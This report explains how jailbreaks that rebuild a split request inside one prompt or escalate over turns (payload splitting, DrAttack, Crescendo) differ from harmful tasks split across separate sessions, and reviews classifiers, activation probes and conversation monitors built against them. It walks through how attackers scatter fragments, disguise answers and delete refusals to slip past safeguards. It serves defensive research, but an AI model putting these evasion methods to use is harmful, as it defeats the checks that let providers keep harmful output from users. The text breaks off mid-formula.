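# Jailbreaks that rebuild a request inside one prompt versus harmful tasks split across separate sessions

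## What a model and its safety checks can see

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models, and both companies try to stop their models from helping with things such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give such help anyway. In many jailbreaks, the attacker splits a forbidden request into fragments that each look harmless, and someone or something later joins the fragments, or the answers to them, into the forbidden result, a step called reassembly.

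Some attackers put all the fragments of a harmful request into one prompt or conversation and have the model reassemble them. Others send the fragments to separate conversations and combine the answers themselves. This difference matters for defence because a check that reads one conversation at a time has every fragment in the first case but only one at a time in the second. It therefore helps to know exactly what text a model reads when it answers and what text each safeguard reads.

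### Turns, contexts, sessions and accounts

Suppose a food company puts an assistant on its website. The underlying model learned enough about cooking in training to write out the recipe for the company's secret sauce, but the company's instructions forbid it to disclose the recipe. Throughout this report, the recipe is a harmless stand-in for whatever a real developer wants to withhold.

Each message in a chat, from the customer or the assistant, is a turn. When the customer sends one, the software gives the model that message along with the company's instructions, the earlier turns, any files the customer has attached and the results of any tools the assistant has used, such as a web search. Together these make up the context, which is everything the model reads when it produces an answer. The model itself stores nothing from one answer to the next. It seems to remember the start of a chat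 because the software includes the transcript in the context each time.

A session is one conversation, or one run of an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps). An account is the identity under which a provider records sessions, and it can hold thousands of them. One person can open several accounts, and a business that builds a product on a provider's model may send all its customers' messages through a single account. Anthropic therefore advises such businesses to store an ID with each call to the model, and to consider giving each user an ID, so that they can trace misuse to an individual.

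In the simplest case, a new session starts with the company's instructions and nothing from the old conversation. But chat products have begun to carry information between sessions. In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's chat history as well as a list of saved memories. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* now lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on the user's plan and region. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics while the user chats, so a deadline mentioned in one conversation is available in the next. The feature is on by default for the free plan and for individual subscribers, and paying users can also have Claude search their old chats. An agent can get much the same effect without a memory feature by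 writing notes to a file and opening the file in a later run.

However, OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's memory does not retain every detail and that ChatGPT uses only what seems relevant to a response. Users can also limit what sessions share. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer projects whose memory stays inside the project. Claude has incognito chats, which add nothing to memory, and ChatGPT has temporary chats, which the user can set to ignore existing memories. Whether two sessions share anything therefore depends on settings. On a personal account, the user controls those settings and may want to keep the sessions separate.

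A provider can hold more than the model reads. Incognito chats never appear in Claude's later contexts, but on business plans Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days, citing safety. OpenAI says that turning memory off does not turn off "limited safety and security uses of context" in rare, high-risk situations. A provider can therefore hold records of ten sessions that never appeared together in one context, though this does not establish that any safeguard reads those records together.

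### What each safeguard reads

Providers stack several safeguards on top of one another, and the safeguards differ in how much text they get to work with.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. Because this safeguard is part of the model, it has access to the full context. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its own jailbreak tests attack the model directly, without the other safeguards used in production, so those results cover only one of several layers of protection.

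Classifiers are separate models that sort text into allowed and disallowed. An input classifier reads the incoming prompt. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, usually without the prompt. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers tried 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With refusal training alone, 86% of the prompts succeeded. With both classifiers added, 4.4% did.

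The input classifier judges a prompt before the model has answered it. The output classifier judges the answer without the prompt, so an answer written in code words agreed earlier in the chat can look innocent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could exploit both limitations, and replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the output together with the input that led to it.

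A conversation monitor reads the transcript as it grows, because some requests look bad only in light of earlier ones. The Astra system card describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which the whole conversation can reveal what the user intends, but typically no single message does. When a classifier or monitor raises an alarm, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The company may also warn users or close their accounts for patterns of violations.

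Account-level review is the only one of these safeguards that routinely covers multiple sessions. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account, which helps it spot behaviour that "might appear violative only in aggregate". When Anthropic used this method to monitor Claude's operation of computers, human reviewers checked the flagged users, and enforcement followed only if they confirmed a violation. However, summaries lose detail, and human review takes time, so the model may have answered long before a reviewer looks at the account. OpenAI has started to use some context from earlier conversations in live answers. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) described short safety notes that carry over from one conversation to another, at that date only for self-harm and harm to others.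 By September, the company was also reporting better handling of context across conversations in its cyber safeguards.

A stateless check evaluates one prompt or one context without records of any other. Refusal training, classifiers and conversation monitors usually work this way. A stateful defence, such as account-level review, keeps records and evaluates a request together with earlier ones, possibly from other contexts.

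### Recall, false alarms and AUC

Suppose nine conversations reach the sauce company's assistant. Four are attempts to get the recipe, and five come from people planning dinner. A detector gives each conversation a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious conversations. The four attempts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The five dinner conversations score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The company flags everything above 0.5.

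Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags. Here it flags three of the four attempts, so recall is 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and here that is one of the five dinner conversations, or 20%. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.25, the detector flags all four attempts and two of the five dinner conversations, which raises recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 40%.

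AUC describes the detector without fixing a threshold. The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being the one that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one (a tie counts as half). Four attempts and five dinner conversations make 20 pairs, and the attempt has the higher score in 17 of them:

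AUC = 17 / 20 = 0.85

A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

A provider usually has to set its detection threshold by the false-positive rate, because nearly all of its traffic is harmless. At a 20% false-positive rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would flag 200,000 of them. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, which would be 1,000 in a million. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. These are refusal or flag rates on ordinary traffic, but they are close to false-positive rates because so little of that traffic is harmful. A detector with a respectable AUC may still have low recall at such a strict threshold, because AUC counts every threshold, including many with more false positives than any provider could accept.

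Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead even more. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of cyberattacks split across sessions. It reports accuracy alongside F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On one attack campaign with very few harmful examples, the paper's best detector had an accuracy of 94.7% but an F1 of 0.063. The detector could be right nearly all the time even though most of its flags were wrong, because harmless events far outnumbered harmful ones.

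### Four ways to go after one recipe

If the customer asks for the recipe directly, the whole purpose is in one sentence, and every safeguard that reads the prompt has the information it needs to judge the request.

The customer can also scatter the words of the request for the recipe among unrelated material in one long prompt, then tell the model to collect them and answer the question they form. The request appears only when the prompt is read as a whole, not in any single passage. Anthropic calls this a reconstruction attack.

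The customer can also approach the recipe over several turns, which is called an escalation attack. The customer asks about tomato sauces in general, then about the company's products, then about a sauce in a similar style. Each request builds on the previous reply, until the model has written out the recipe. Any one turn may look mild, but the transcript shows the requests moving toward the recipe.

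Finally, the customer can avoid mentioning the company or its sauce. In one session the customer asks which vinegar suits tomatoes, in another how long onions take to turn sweet, and in a third how to thicken a sauce without flour. These are ordinary cooking questions that the company would be happy for its assistant to answer. The customer then combines the answers at home and has something close to the secret recipe. This is cross-context splitting, in which each context contains a fragment of the task and none contains the overall purpose. The customer needs to know more to use this method, including which questions to ask and how the answers fit together, and has no model to point out mistakes such as the wrong vinegar.

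### Where the fragments meet, and who joins them

Mehta and colleagues distinguish their benchmark from earlier work on splitting by where the fragments go. They write that the earlier attacks reassemble the fragments inside a single context, "often with the model performing the reassembly", while their own benchmark sends the fragments to separate sessions with no shared context. As the word "often" indicates, whether the fragments meet in one context is a separate question from whether the model reassembles them. The reassembly can also be done outside the model by a person, a script, or a second model that the provider does not control.

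| | The model does the reassembly | Someone outside does the reassembly |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments meet in one context | The customer scatters the request through one prompt, or approaches the recipe over several turns | The customer asks all the cooking questions in one chat and joins the answers on paper |
| Fragments stay in separate contexts | Empty: a model can only join what is in its context | The customer asks the cooking questions in separate sessions and joins the answers on paper |

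The outright request has no place in the table, since nobody has divided it.

The empty cell is empty by definition, but an attack that starts there can move to another row. If the customer pastes all the answers into a last session and asks the assistant to combine them, the fragments appear together in one context, and the attack then belongs in the row above. A memory feature can also carry part of one session into the next without being asked, for example by saving a note that the user is working on a tomato sauce with sweet onions. The later context then holds more than the attacker put there, but how much more depends on what the software happened to save, so memory is a poor basis for a defence.

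In the mixed case, top right, a check that reads one message at a time gets a question about vinegar and then a question about onions, just as it would if the sessions were separate. A conversation monitor has all the questions in view, but the recipe request never appears in the chat, even in pieces, and the model never writes the recipe. The monitor would have to infer the purpose from the selection of questions, and somebody cooking dinner could have sent the same list.

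## Splitting or escalating a request inside one context

Reconstruction and escalation attacks both put all their material into one context, where a safeguard can have access to the same text as the model. Whether the safeguard detects the attack depends on how the attack works.

### How a model rebuilds a divided request

A reconstruction attack starts from a request that the model would refuse, such as "write out the recipe for the company's secret sauce". The attacker splits the request into fragments of one or a few words. "Secret", "sauce" and "recipe" all appear in ordinary messages to a food company, so a filter that refused every message containing one of them would make the assistant useless. The attacker then puts the fragments in one prompt among other material, along with something that leads the model to join them and answer the resulting request as if the attacker had made it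 outright.

An input classifier classifies the prompt before the model has joined the fragments, so to catch the attack it has to reconstruct the request itself. The classifier is often a smaller model than the one it protects (Cunningham and colleagues built theirs from Claude Haiku 3.5 to guard larger Claude models), so it may fail to reconstruct a request that the larger model can.

The fragments can also arrive in files. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, gives the example of someone hiding pieces of an instruction in different sections of the résumés that an assistant screens. When the assistant summarises the material together, the pieces combine and push it towards a good rating regardless of the applicant's qualifications. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf, and its victim is the employer who uses the assistant.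 As in a jailbreak, though, the fragments combine in the model's context.

### From payload splitting to reconstruction attacks

Even before chatbots, malware writers cut a payload, the part of a program that does the damage, into pieces that would not individually set off a security scanner. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) calls the language-model version, in which the target model recombines the pieces, "payload splitting" and cites a 2022 description of such attacks. The paper also counts attacks spread over several turns as payload splitting. That makes sense when classifying attacks by where the harmful material sits, though in an escalation attack the model often has no sentence to reassemble.

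Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, tried payload splitting on OpenAI's models, including ChatGPT. They had noticed that a model that follows instructions well can do some of what a programming language does, such as storing text under a name, joining two pieces of text and carrying out steps in order. A prompt can therefore contain a request in pieces, with directions for assembling them, and the model will follow those directions.

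The researchers wrote 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. They counted a prompt as successful if neither OpenAI's input filter nor its output filter reacted and the model did not reply with useless text. Split prompts succeeded in 11 of the 12 scenarios (92%) that OpenAI's defences had stopped without an attack. The other 13 scenarios, which were all the scams and product promotions and three of the five phishing scenarios, had got through when the researchers simply asked. After Kang and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI changed its defences to stop many of the specific prompts, but modified versions still worked when the paper came out.

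A year later, *DrAttack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. Its program divided a harmful request into phrases and wrote a prompt that led the target model to rejoin them. Human reviewers judged that it succeeded on 80% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 15% for the best earlier attack tested in the paper. The rate was 84% on GPT-3.5, 80% on Gemini Pro, 47% on Claude 1 and 26% on Claude 2. On open models it ranged from 37% to 98%.

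When Li and colleagues used a GPT model as the judge, the GPT-4 figure fell from 80% to 63%. They attribute such gaps to the automated judge misclassifying answers that gave the harmful content and then added a disclaimer. Both figures describe GPT-4 as it stood in June 2023 and are not estimates for current models.

Splitting still worked against later models. Cunningham and colleagues reported that when Anthropic had people attack its first Constitutional Classifiers, which then guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, some got past the input classifier with reconstruction attacks. This defence was far stronger than the filters of 2023, and attackers often had to do more to get past it. Splitting hides the request but leaves the answer in plain words, which an output classifier can read, so attackers also had the model disguise its answer where they needed to.

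### What reassembly gives away

To write out the sauce recipe, the model has to infer that the attacker is asking for it. It must therefore combine the scattered information somewhere in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Otherwise it cannot answer, and the attack fails. A model that gets a single question about vinegar in a separate session can answer it without inferring anything about the recipe.

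Li and colleagues ran into this requirement when they designed their attack. They write that a model easily rejects a plain instruction to join the fragments and answer, because following it requires the model to understand how the phrases relate, and it then recognises what they mean together. They therefore had to disguise the joining as well as the request. In two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, they also found that words of refusal became much less likely at the start of a reply when the request arrived in fragments. So a model can understand a request well enough to answer it and still fail to treat it as one it should refuse.

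Kang and colleagues concluded that a separate filter that reads only the prompt should be limited in what it can catch. They compared a prompt to a program and pointed out that, in general, the only way to find out what a sufficiently complex program does is to run it. This follows from the halting problem, a result in computer science that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

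The theorem covers all possible programs, but a food company's filter does not have to judge every possible prompt correctly. It can refuse anything that looks like an assembly puzzle, even if that blocks some harmless puzzles. The argument is more useful as a reason to keep checking after the model has started to run. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks often became detectable once the model began its answer, because the reassembled text tended to resemble the ciphers that their classifiers had learned to block. This was one reason they moved to the exchange classifier.

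Anthropic also checks the model's activations with a probe, a small classifier that takes them as input. The company argues that tricking a model into a bad answer is much easier than controlling its internal state.

A safeguard can still miss the attack, even though the answer shows that the model has reconstructed the request. Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool of the time over the outputs of their attack, and the success rate dropped only slightly because the tool let most of the harmful answers through.

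### What the disguise costs the attacker

A model under a reconstruction attack must find the fragments of the request, join them and answer the question, often in a disguised form. Cunningham and colleagues measured how this extra work affects the quality of the answers. They gave Claude Opus 4 the questions from GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics, and had it reason before choosing an answer. It got 74.2% right when asked normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that each split the request and disguised the output.

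GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. Under the more damaging attack, Claude did only a little better than that. Under the milder attack, it kept about half of its advantage over guessing.

Success rates like those in *DrAttack* do not capture this loss. They count a response as a success if it answers the forbidden request, and a reviewer may not notice that a temperature or a quantity is wrong. Li and colleagues also compared their attack's answers with those of a model without safety training, and found them about as close to that model's answers as other attacks' answers were. But they measured the similarity of whole texts, and two sauce recipes can score as nearly identical even if one has ten times too much salt.

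The gap between 32.3% and 49% matters more to a provider than either number because it shows that the loss of ability depends on the attack, which the attacker chooses. If the model lost 40 points under every reconstruction attack, the provider could count that loss as part of its protection, since an attacker who got past the classifiers would have a much worse assistant. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that attackers can probably find methods that preserve more of the model's ability, but two attacks are too few to show how small the loss could become. The test also does not separate the effect of joining fragments from the effect of writing in disguise, because both attacks involved both.

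Later evidence supports their worry. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.6, using five biology benchmarks. Stronger models lost less of their ability. At its highest reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Losses tended to remain on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, and they also looked substantial in a preliminary test of agents.

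Most of those 28 jailbreaks do not get past current production classifiers, so an attacker can't necessarily use one just because it causes little loss of ability. However, the researchers point to one method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that gets past deployed safeguards with no meaningful loss. They advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's ability when arguing that the model is safe to release. The study covers only Claude models and biology, but its results are reason enough not to assume that the Opus 4 figures apply to newer models.

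### How earlier turns make the last request a small step

In an escalation attack, the attacker gets the model to supply much of the material. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced the best-known version, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker opens with a harmless general question, then uses each later message to ask for a little more of something in the model's last reply. The researchers compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who agree to a small favour become more likely to agree to a larger one.

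In the sauce example, once the assistant has described a few styles of sauce, the customer can write "that one" or "make it more exact" without mentioning a secret recipe. A filter that checks only the customer's messages has very little evidence of the request, because the revealing words are in the assistant's replies.

Russinovich and colleagues tested the effect of earlier turns on Llama 2 70B, an open model whose word probabilities they could read. They used a three-turn conversation meant to end in a paragraph containing a certain swear word. They first asked about the history of swearing in English, then about the history of that word, and finally for a paragraph using "it". They treated a reply starting with "Sure" as a sign that the model would comply, and one starting with "I", as in "I cannot", as a sign of refusal.

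The probability that the model complied with the last turn was 99.9% with all three turns in place and 17.3% without the first. When the researchers restored the full conversation but named the word in the last message instead of writing "it", the probability fell below 1%. High compliance therefore depended on both the earlier turns and a final request that did not name the word.

They also fed the model its own earlier reply one sentence at a time, and compliance became more likely as the related text built up. The rise continued even when they removed the most influential sentence, so no single sentence was responsible. A sentence in which the model remarked that the word was controversial did interrupt the rise. The experiment closely examines one short conversation about swearing, on a model that many others have since surpassed, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to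 the rest. Even so, it shows the mechanism directly, unlike a success rate.

After a successful attack, the transcript contains the forbidden text and the steps that led to it. When the researchers ran Crescendo by hand on Google's Gemini, a filter reacted to the finished output on two of the ten tasks even though the model had complied.

The transcript may not contain the refusals, however. When the target refused a message, the researchers' automated tool deleted that message from the conversation and tried another wording, up to ten times. In chat products that let users edit messages, the researchers did the same by hand. A monitor that reads only the final conversation therefore sees no refusals. The deleted attempts would be strong evidence of what the user wanted, but only a provider that had kept them could use them.

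Crescendo worked very well against the models of early 2024. The automated tool made ten attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. On GPT-4, 56.2% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded for 49 of the 50 requests. On Gemini Pro, 82.6% succeeded, with at least one success for every request.

### Why a harmful answer can look harmless from inside

A reconstruction attack hides a request that the model then has to recover. In an escalation attack, the model may write the forbidden answer without ever processing anything that resembles a forbidden request. Russinovich and others at Microsoft looked for signs of this in the model's activations.

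In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on harmful and harmless exchanges of one question and one answer. The probe was 99.7% accurate on new exchanges of the same kind from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They then took the final answers from five successful Crescendo conversations and ran each answer through the model several times, with different amounts of the preceding conversation. Although the wording of the answer stayed the same, the probe classed less of it as harmful as more turns were included, usually with a sharp drop as soon as the researchers added one earlier turn. With the whole conversation included, the activations for the answer were closer to those for harmless text.

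The researchers saw the same pattern in a version of the model with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model so that its output breaks down when it starts to generate harmful content. Its developers reported that it cut the average success rate of a range of single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time.

This weakens the argument that harm must be detectable inside a model because the model has to understand what it is answering. The model had the information, since it wrote the answer, but the pattern the probe had learned to associate with harm was mostly missing. The probe had learned only from single exchanges, and one trained on long conversations might pick up other signs. Five conversations with an 8-billion-parameter model are not enough to show whether it would.

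Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested one part of the original explanation, Russinovich and colleagues' suggestion that models give special weight to text they generated themselves. They pasted the whole earlier conversation into a single user message, which removed any marker that the replies came from the model. The probe results hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. The effect seems to come from the content of the replies, regardless of who wrote them. This suggests that the number of turns matters less than what has built up in the context, though it doesn't give attackers a useful shortcut because they would have to write the replies themselves.

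### Escalation attacks on newer models

Success rates for multi-turn attacks are hard to compare because researchers allow different numbers of tries and use different judges of success. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran five attacks on the same 159 harmful requests. They first ran each attack with its original settings, including its original judge and up to 50 messages to the target. Then they ran all five under the same rules, with at most ten messages and no restarts, and counted an attack as successful only if three automated judges agreed.

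| Attack | GPT-4o, original set-up | GPT-4o, equal terms | GPT-5, original set-up | GPT-5, equal terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

Crescendo has the second-lowest success rate on GPT-4o in the original set-up but the highest when the attacks are compared on equal terms. Much of its successors' apparent advantage came from extra attempts and lenient judges. The most extreme case is Foot-In-The-Door, which succeeded on 71.1% of requests to GPT-5 by its own judge, but on 12% when Zhang and colleagues kept the generous budget and required all three judges to agree.

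The early finding that Crescendo works on most requests therefore held for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5, against which Crescendo failed more than four times out of five. Zhang and colleagues caution that results on commercial models may reflect the classifiers and monitoring around the model as well as the model itself, so refusal training may not be the only reason the attack failed.

Later tests support the proposed mechanism better than they support the reported success rates. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's method of writing messages with those of other attacks, success fell substantially. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks when compared under equal conditions, both use the target's latest reply to write each message, while the other three plan their messages in advance. This is consistent with the attack depending on building on what the model has just written,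 though the researchers offer that only as a possible explanation. They also combined Crescendo's messages with X-Teaming's methods for retrying and restarting, which worked better than either original attack on 19 of 21 models. The 18.3% success rate on GPT-5 therefore applies to one version of the attack, and a determined attacker could improve on it.

Some successes in multi-turn tests have little to do with escalation. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an attacking model held five conversations each with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, and three of those succeeded in the first round, with no earlier messages to build on. The fourth succeeded in the second round, when GPT-5.2 complied with a reframed version of a request it had first refused. The sample is too small to rank the three models, and the attacking model refused to write some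 of the messages meant for Gemini. But counting only how many conversations ended in a jailbreak would make all four look like multi-turn successes, even though a check on the first message alone could have covered the whole request in three of them.

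## Defences that read the whole prompt or conversation

Reconstruction and escalation attacks leave their evidence in one context, but a safeguard can still miss it by checking too little of that context or checking it too early. Anthropic's original pair of input and output classifiers had both problems. Researchers have therefore built safeguards that check more of the context and recheck it as the answer or conversation grows.

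### Judging the answer together with the prompt

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules about what to allow and what to block. The sample rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* list explaining high-school chemistry as permitted and purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden. The researchers also had models translate, reword and disguise the examples, and generate multi-turn attacks, so the classifiers learned from jailbreaks as well as outright requests.

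The exchange classifier first scores the prompt on its own, as an input classifier does. As the model writes its answer, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens (words and pieces of words) together with the prompt and the answer so far. If the score passes a threshold at any point, the system stops the answer.

Suppose a customer of the sauce company scatters the request for the recipe through a long prompt and asks the assistant to refer to the ingredients as car parts. The classifier may give the prompt a low score because it fails to put the request together. If the assistant begins by writing out the rebuilt request, the classifier no longer has to reassemble it. If the assistant immediately answers with instructions for frying two spark plugs in oil, an output classifier receives only text that appears to be about cars, whereas the exchange classifier also receives the line in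 the prompt that explains what a spark plug stands for.

Cunningham and colleagues let their input classifier keep reading once the answer began, rather than training a new kind of classifier. Any improvement should therefore come mostly from seeing the prompt and answer together, but the change also replaced the smaller model that had judged answers in the old system with a stronger one.

### Making constant checking affordable

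The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced. To reduce this cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only sends the exchange to the larger classifier. About 10% of traffic was passed on this way. The cascade cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier, although updating the larger classifier accounted for a threefold saving by itself.

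The small classifier still made up about 77% of the remaining cost because it had to read everything. The researchers replaced it with a linear probe, which reuses the activations that the guarded model computes anyway. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A higher z means the exchange looks more harmful. In an example with Google's Gemma models, the researchers estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

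Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can open with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe to score that shared opening near one half, even though nothing in it is harmful yet.

Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving more weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely harmful. They first average z over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a detection. They then weight each token's error in proportion to e^z. If two parts of a harmful exchange score −3 and +3, the second gets 99.75% of the weight. The probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it reacts when the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on any high-scoring false positive. This suits reconstruction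 attacks well, since their fragments look harmless until the model joins them.

The researchers tried the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming (attacks made to test a system). It nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two separate classifiers. However, nobody had designed these attacks to fool the probe.

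In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. For those exchanges, the decision uses a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

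Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a probe on single exchanges, and it detected harm less reliably as a conversation escalated. Anthropic included attacks over several turns in its probe's training data, so its probe may do better. But Cunningham and colleagues do not give separate results for reconstruction and escalation attacks, so their figures don't show whether it does.

### Testing the classifiers against paid attackers

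Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning strategies that work on most questions in a field. Each participant tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the responses against lists of points taken from an unguarded model's answers. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of the eight responses scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

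| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% |

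Participants found 13 vulnerabilities in the older system and 2 in the exchange classifier, but they sent three times as many queries to the older system, so the rate per query fell by only about half. If the two systems had been equally easy to break, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would have occurred by chance about one time in four.

The evidence for the wider view in general is stronger. All three newer systems judge the answer together with the prompt, and they had 8 vulnerabilities in total across about 993,000 queries. The older system had 13 in 695,000, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. Both calculations treat every query as an independent chance of success, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since one person may send thousands of queries while working on a single attack.

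The test also differed between systems. The systems guarded different models, which Cunningham and colleagues think had little effect because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their grading lists. Some of those changes should have made attacks easier to develop, so the later systems may be somewhat better than the table suggests. But the campaigns cannot separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the new rules.

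Participants found four attacks on the older system that got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after a reported 100 hours of work, and none on the production system in about 1,700 hours.

Participants in the bounty programme also found no attack that made the two-stage cascade answer every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. However, experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Cunningham and colleagues present this intermediate system as their production-grade defence and report that no attack on it succeeded on all eight questions, which is true only of the bounty programme. The outside experts' success is also a reason for caution about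 the final system, since the programme could have missed jailbreaks for that too.

Every question in these campaigns was about weapons, and the classifiers were trained using a constitution written for that subject. The results therefore do not show how well this design would protect against fraud or cyberattacks, where ordinary work often looks like misuse.

It is also unclear whether the campaigns tested cross-context splitting. The appendix on red-teaming does not specify whether participants could collect parts of an answer in several chats, join them and submit the result. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some participants in the campaign for the original classifiers tried breaking harmful tasks into innocuous parts. The researchers also pooled each participant's results across reports, and the best participant answered six of the ten questions in detail similar to an unguarded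 model's. But this pooling counts whole answers to different questions, so it does not measure what someone could assemble from fragments of one answer.

That earlier campaign also points to a limit of reading both sides of an exchange. One of the two main successful strategies was to reword a harmful question so that it looked harmless. The researchers believe this mostly exploited the grading and produced less useful answers. Still, if a question and its answer both look ordinary, reading them together adds little.

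### Rereading a conversation after every message

A sequential monitor rereads the whole conversation after each new message and checks whether the requests are adding up to something harmful.

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering systems. Each task has a version divided into harmless-looking steps. On average, 87% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-4o. The researchers had a cheap model with a carefully written prompt judge each step together with the ones before it. This monitor reached a defence success rate of 93%, better than OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4, while cutting costs by 90% and delays by half.

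Chen and colleagues report that their monitor also remained effective when they mixed in many unrelated tasks and used automated red-teaming against it. They call guarding against such attacks "surprisingly easy". Their attacks divide a task, as cross-context splitting does, but put all the fragments in one conversation. The ease of the defence depends on the monitor being able to read those fragments together.

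How well a defence that reads the whole conversation works also seems to depend on the monitor and the attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a sequential monitor on 6,000 conversations. The monitor caught only about 12% of successful jailbreaks and flagged about 15% of clean conversations.

### Auditing the user's requests together

A sequential monitor can also be simple. In *The Salami Slicing Threat*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed an escalation attack, named after a fraud that steals many sums too small to notice, and proposed a defence called cumulative query auditing. After each turn, the defence collects all the user's messages, without the replies, and asks a model whether they are harmful when read together. If the model judges that they are, the assistant refuses the latest message.

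The idea rests on an assumption about how harm adds up. Let hₖ be the harm that message k adds to the conversation before it. The researchers assume that

h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≈ H

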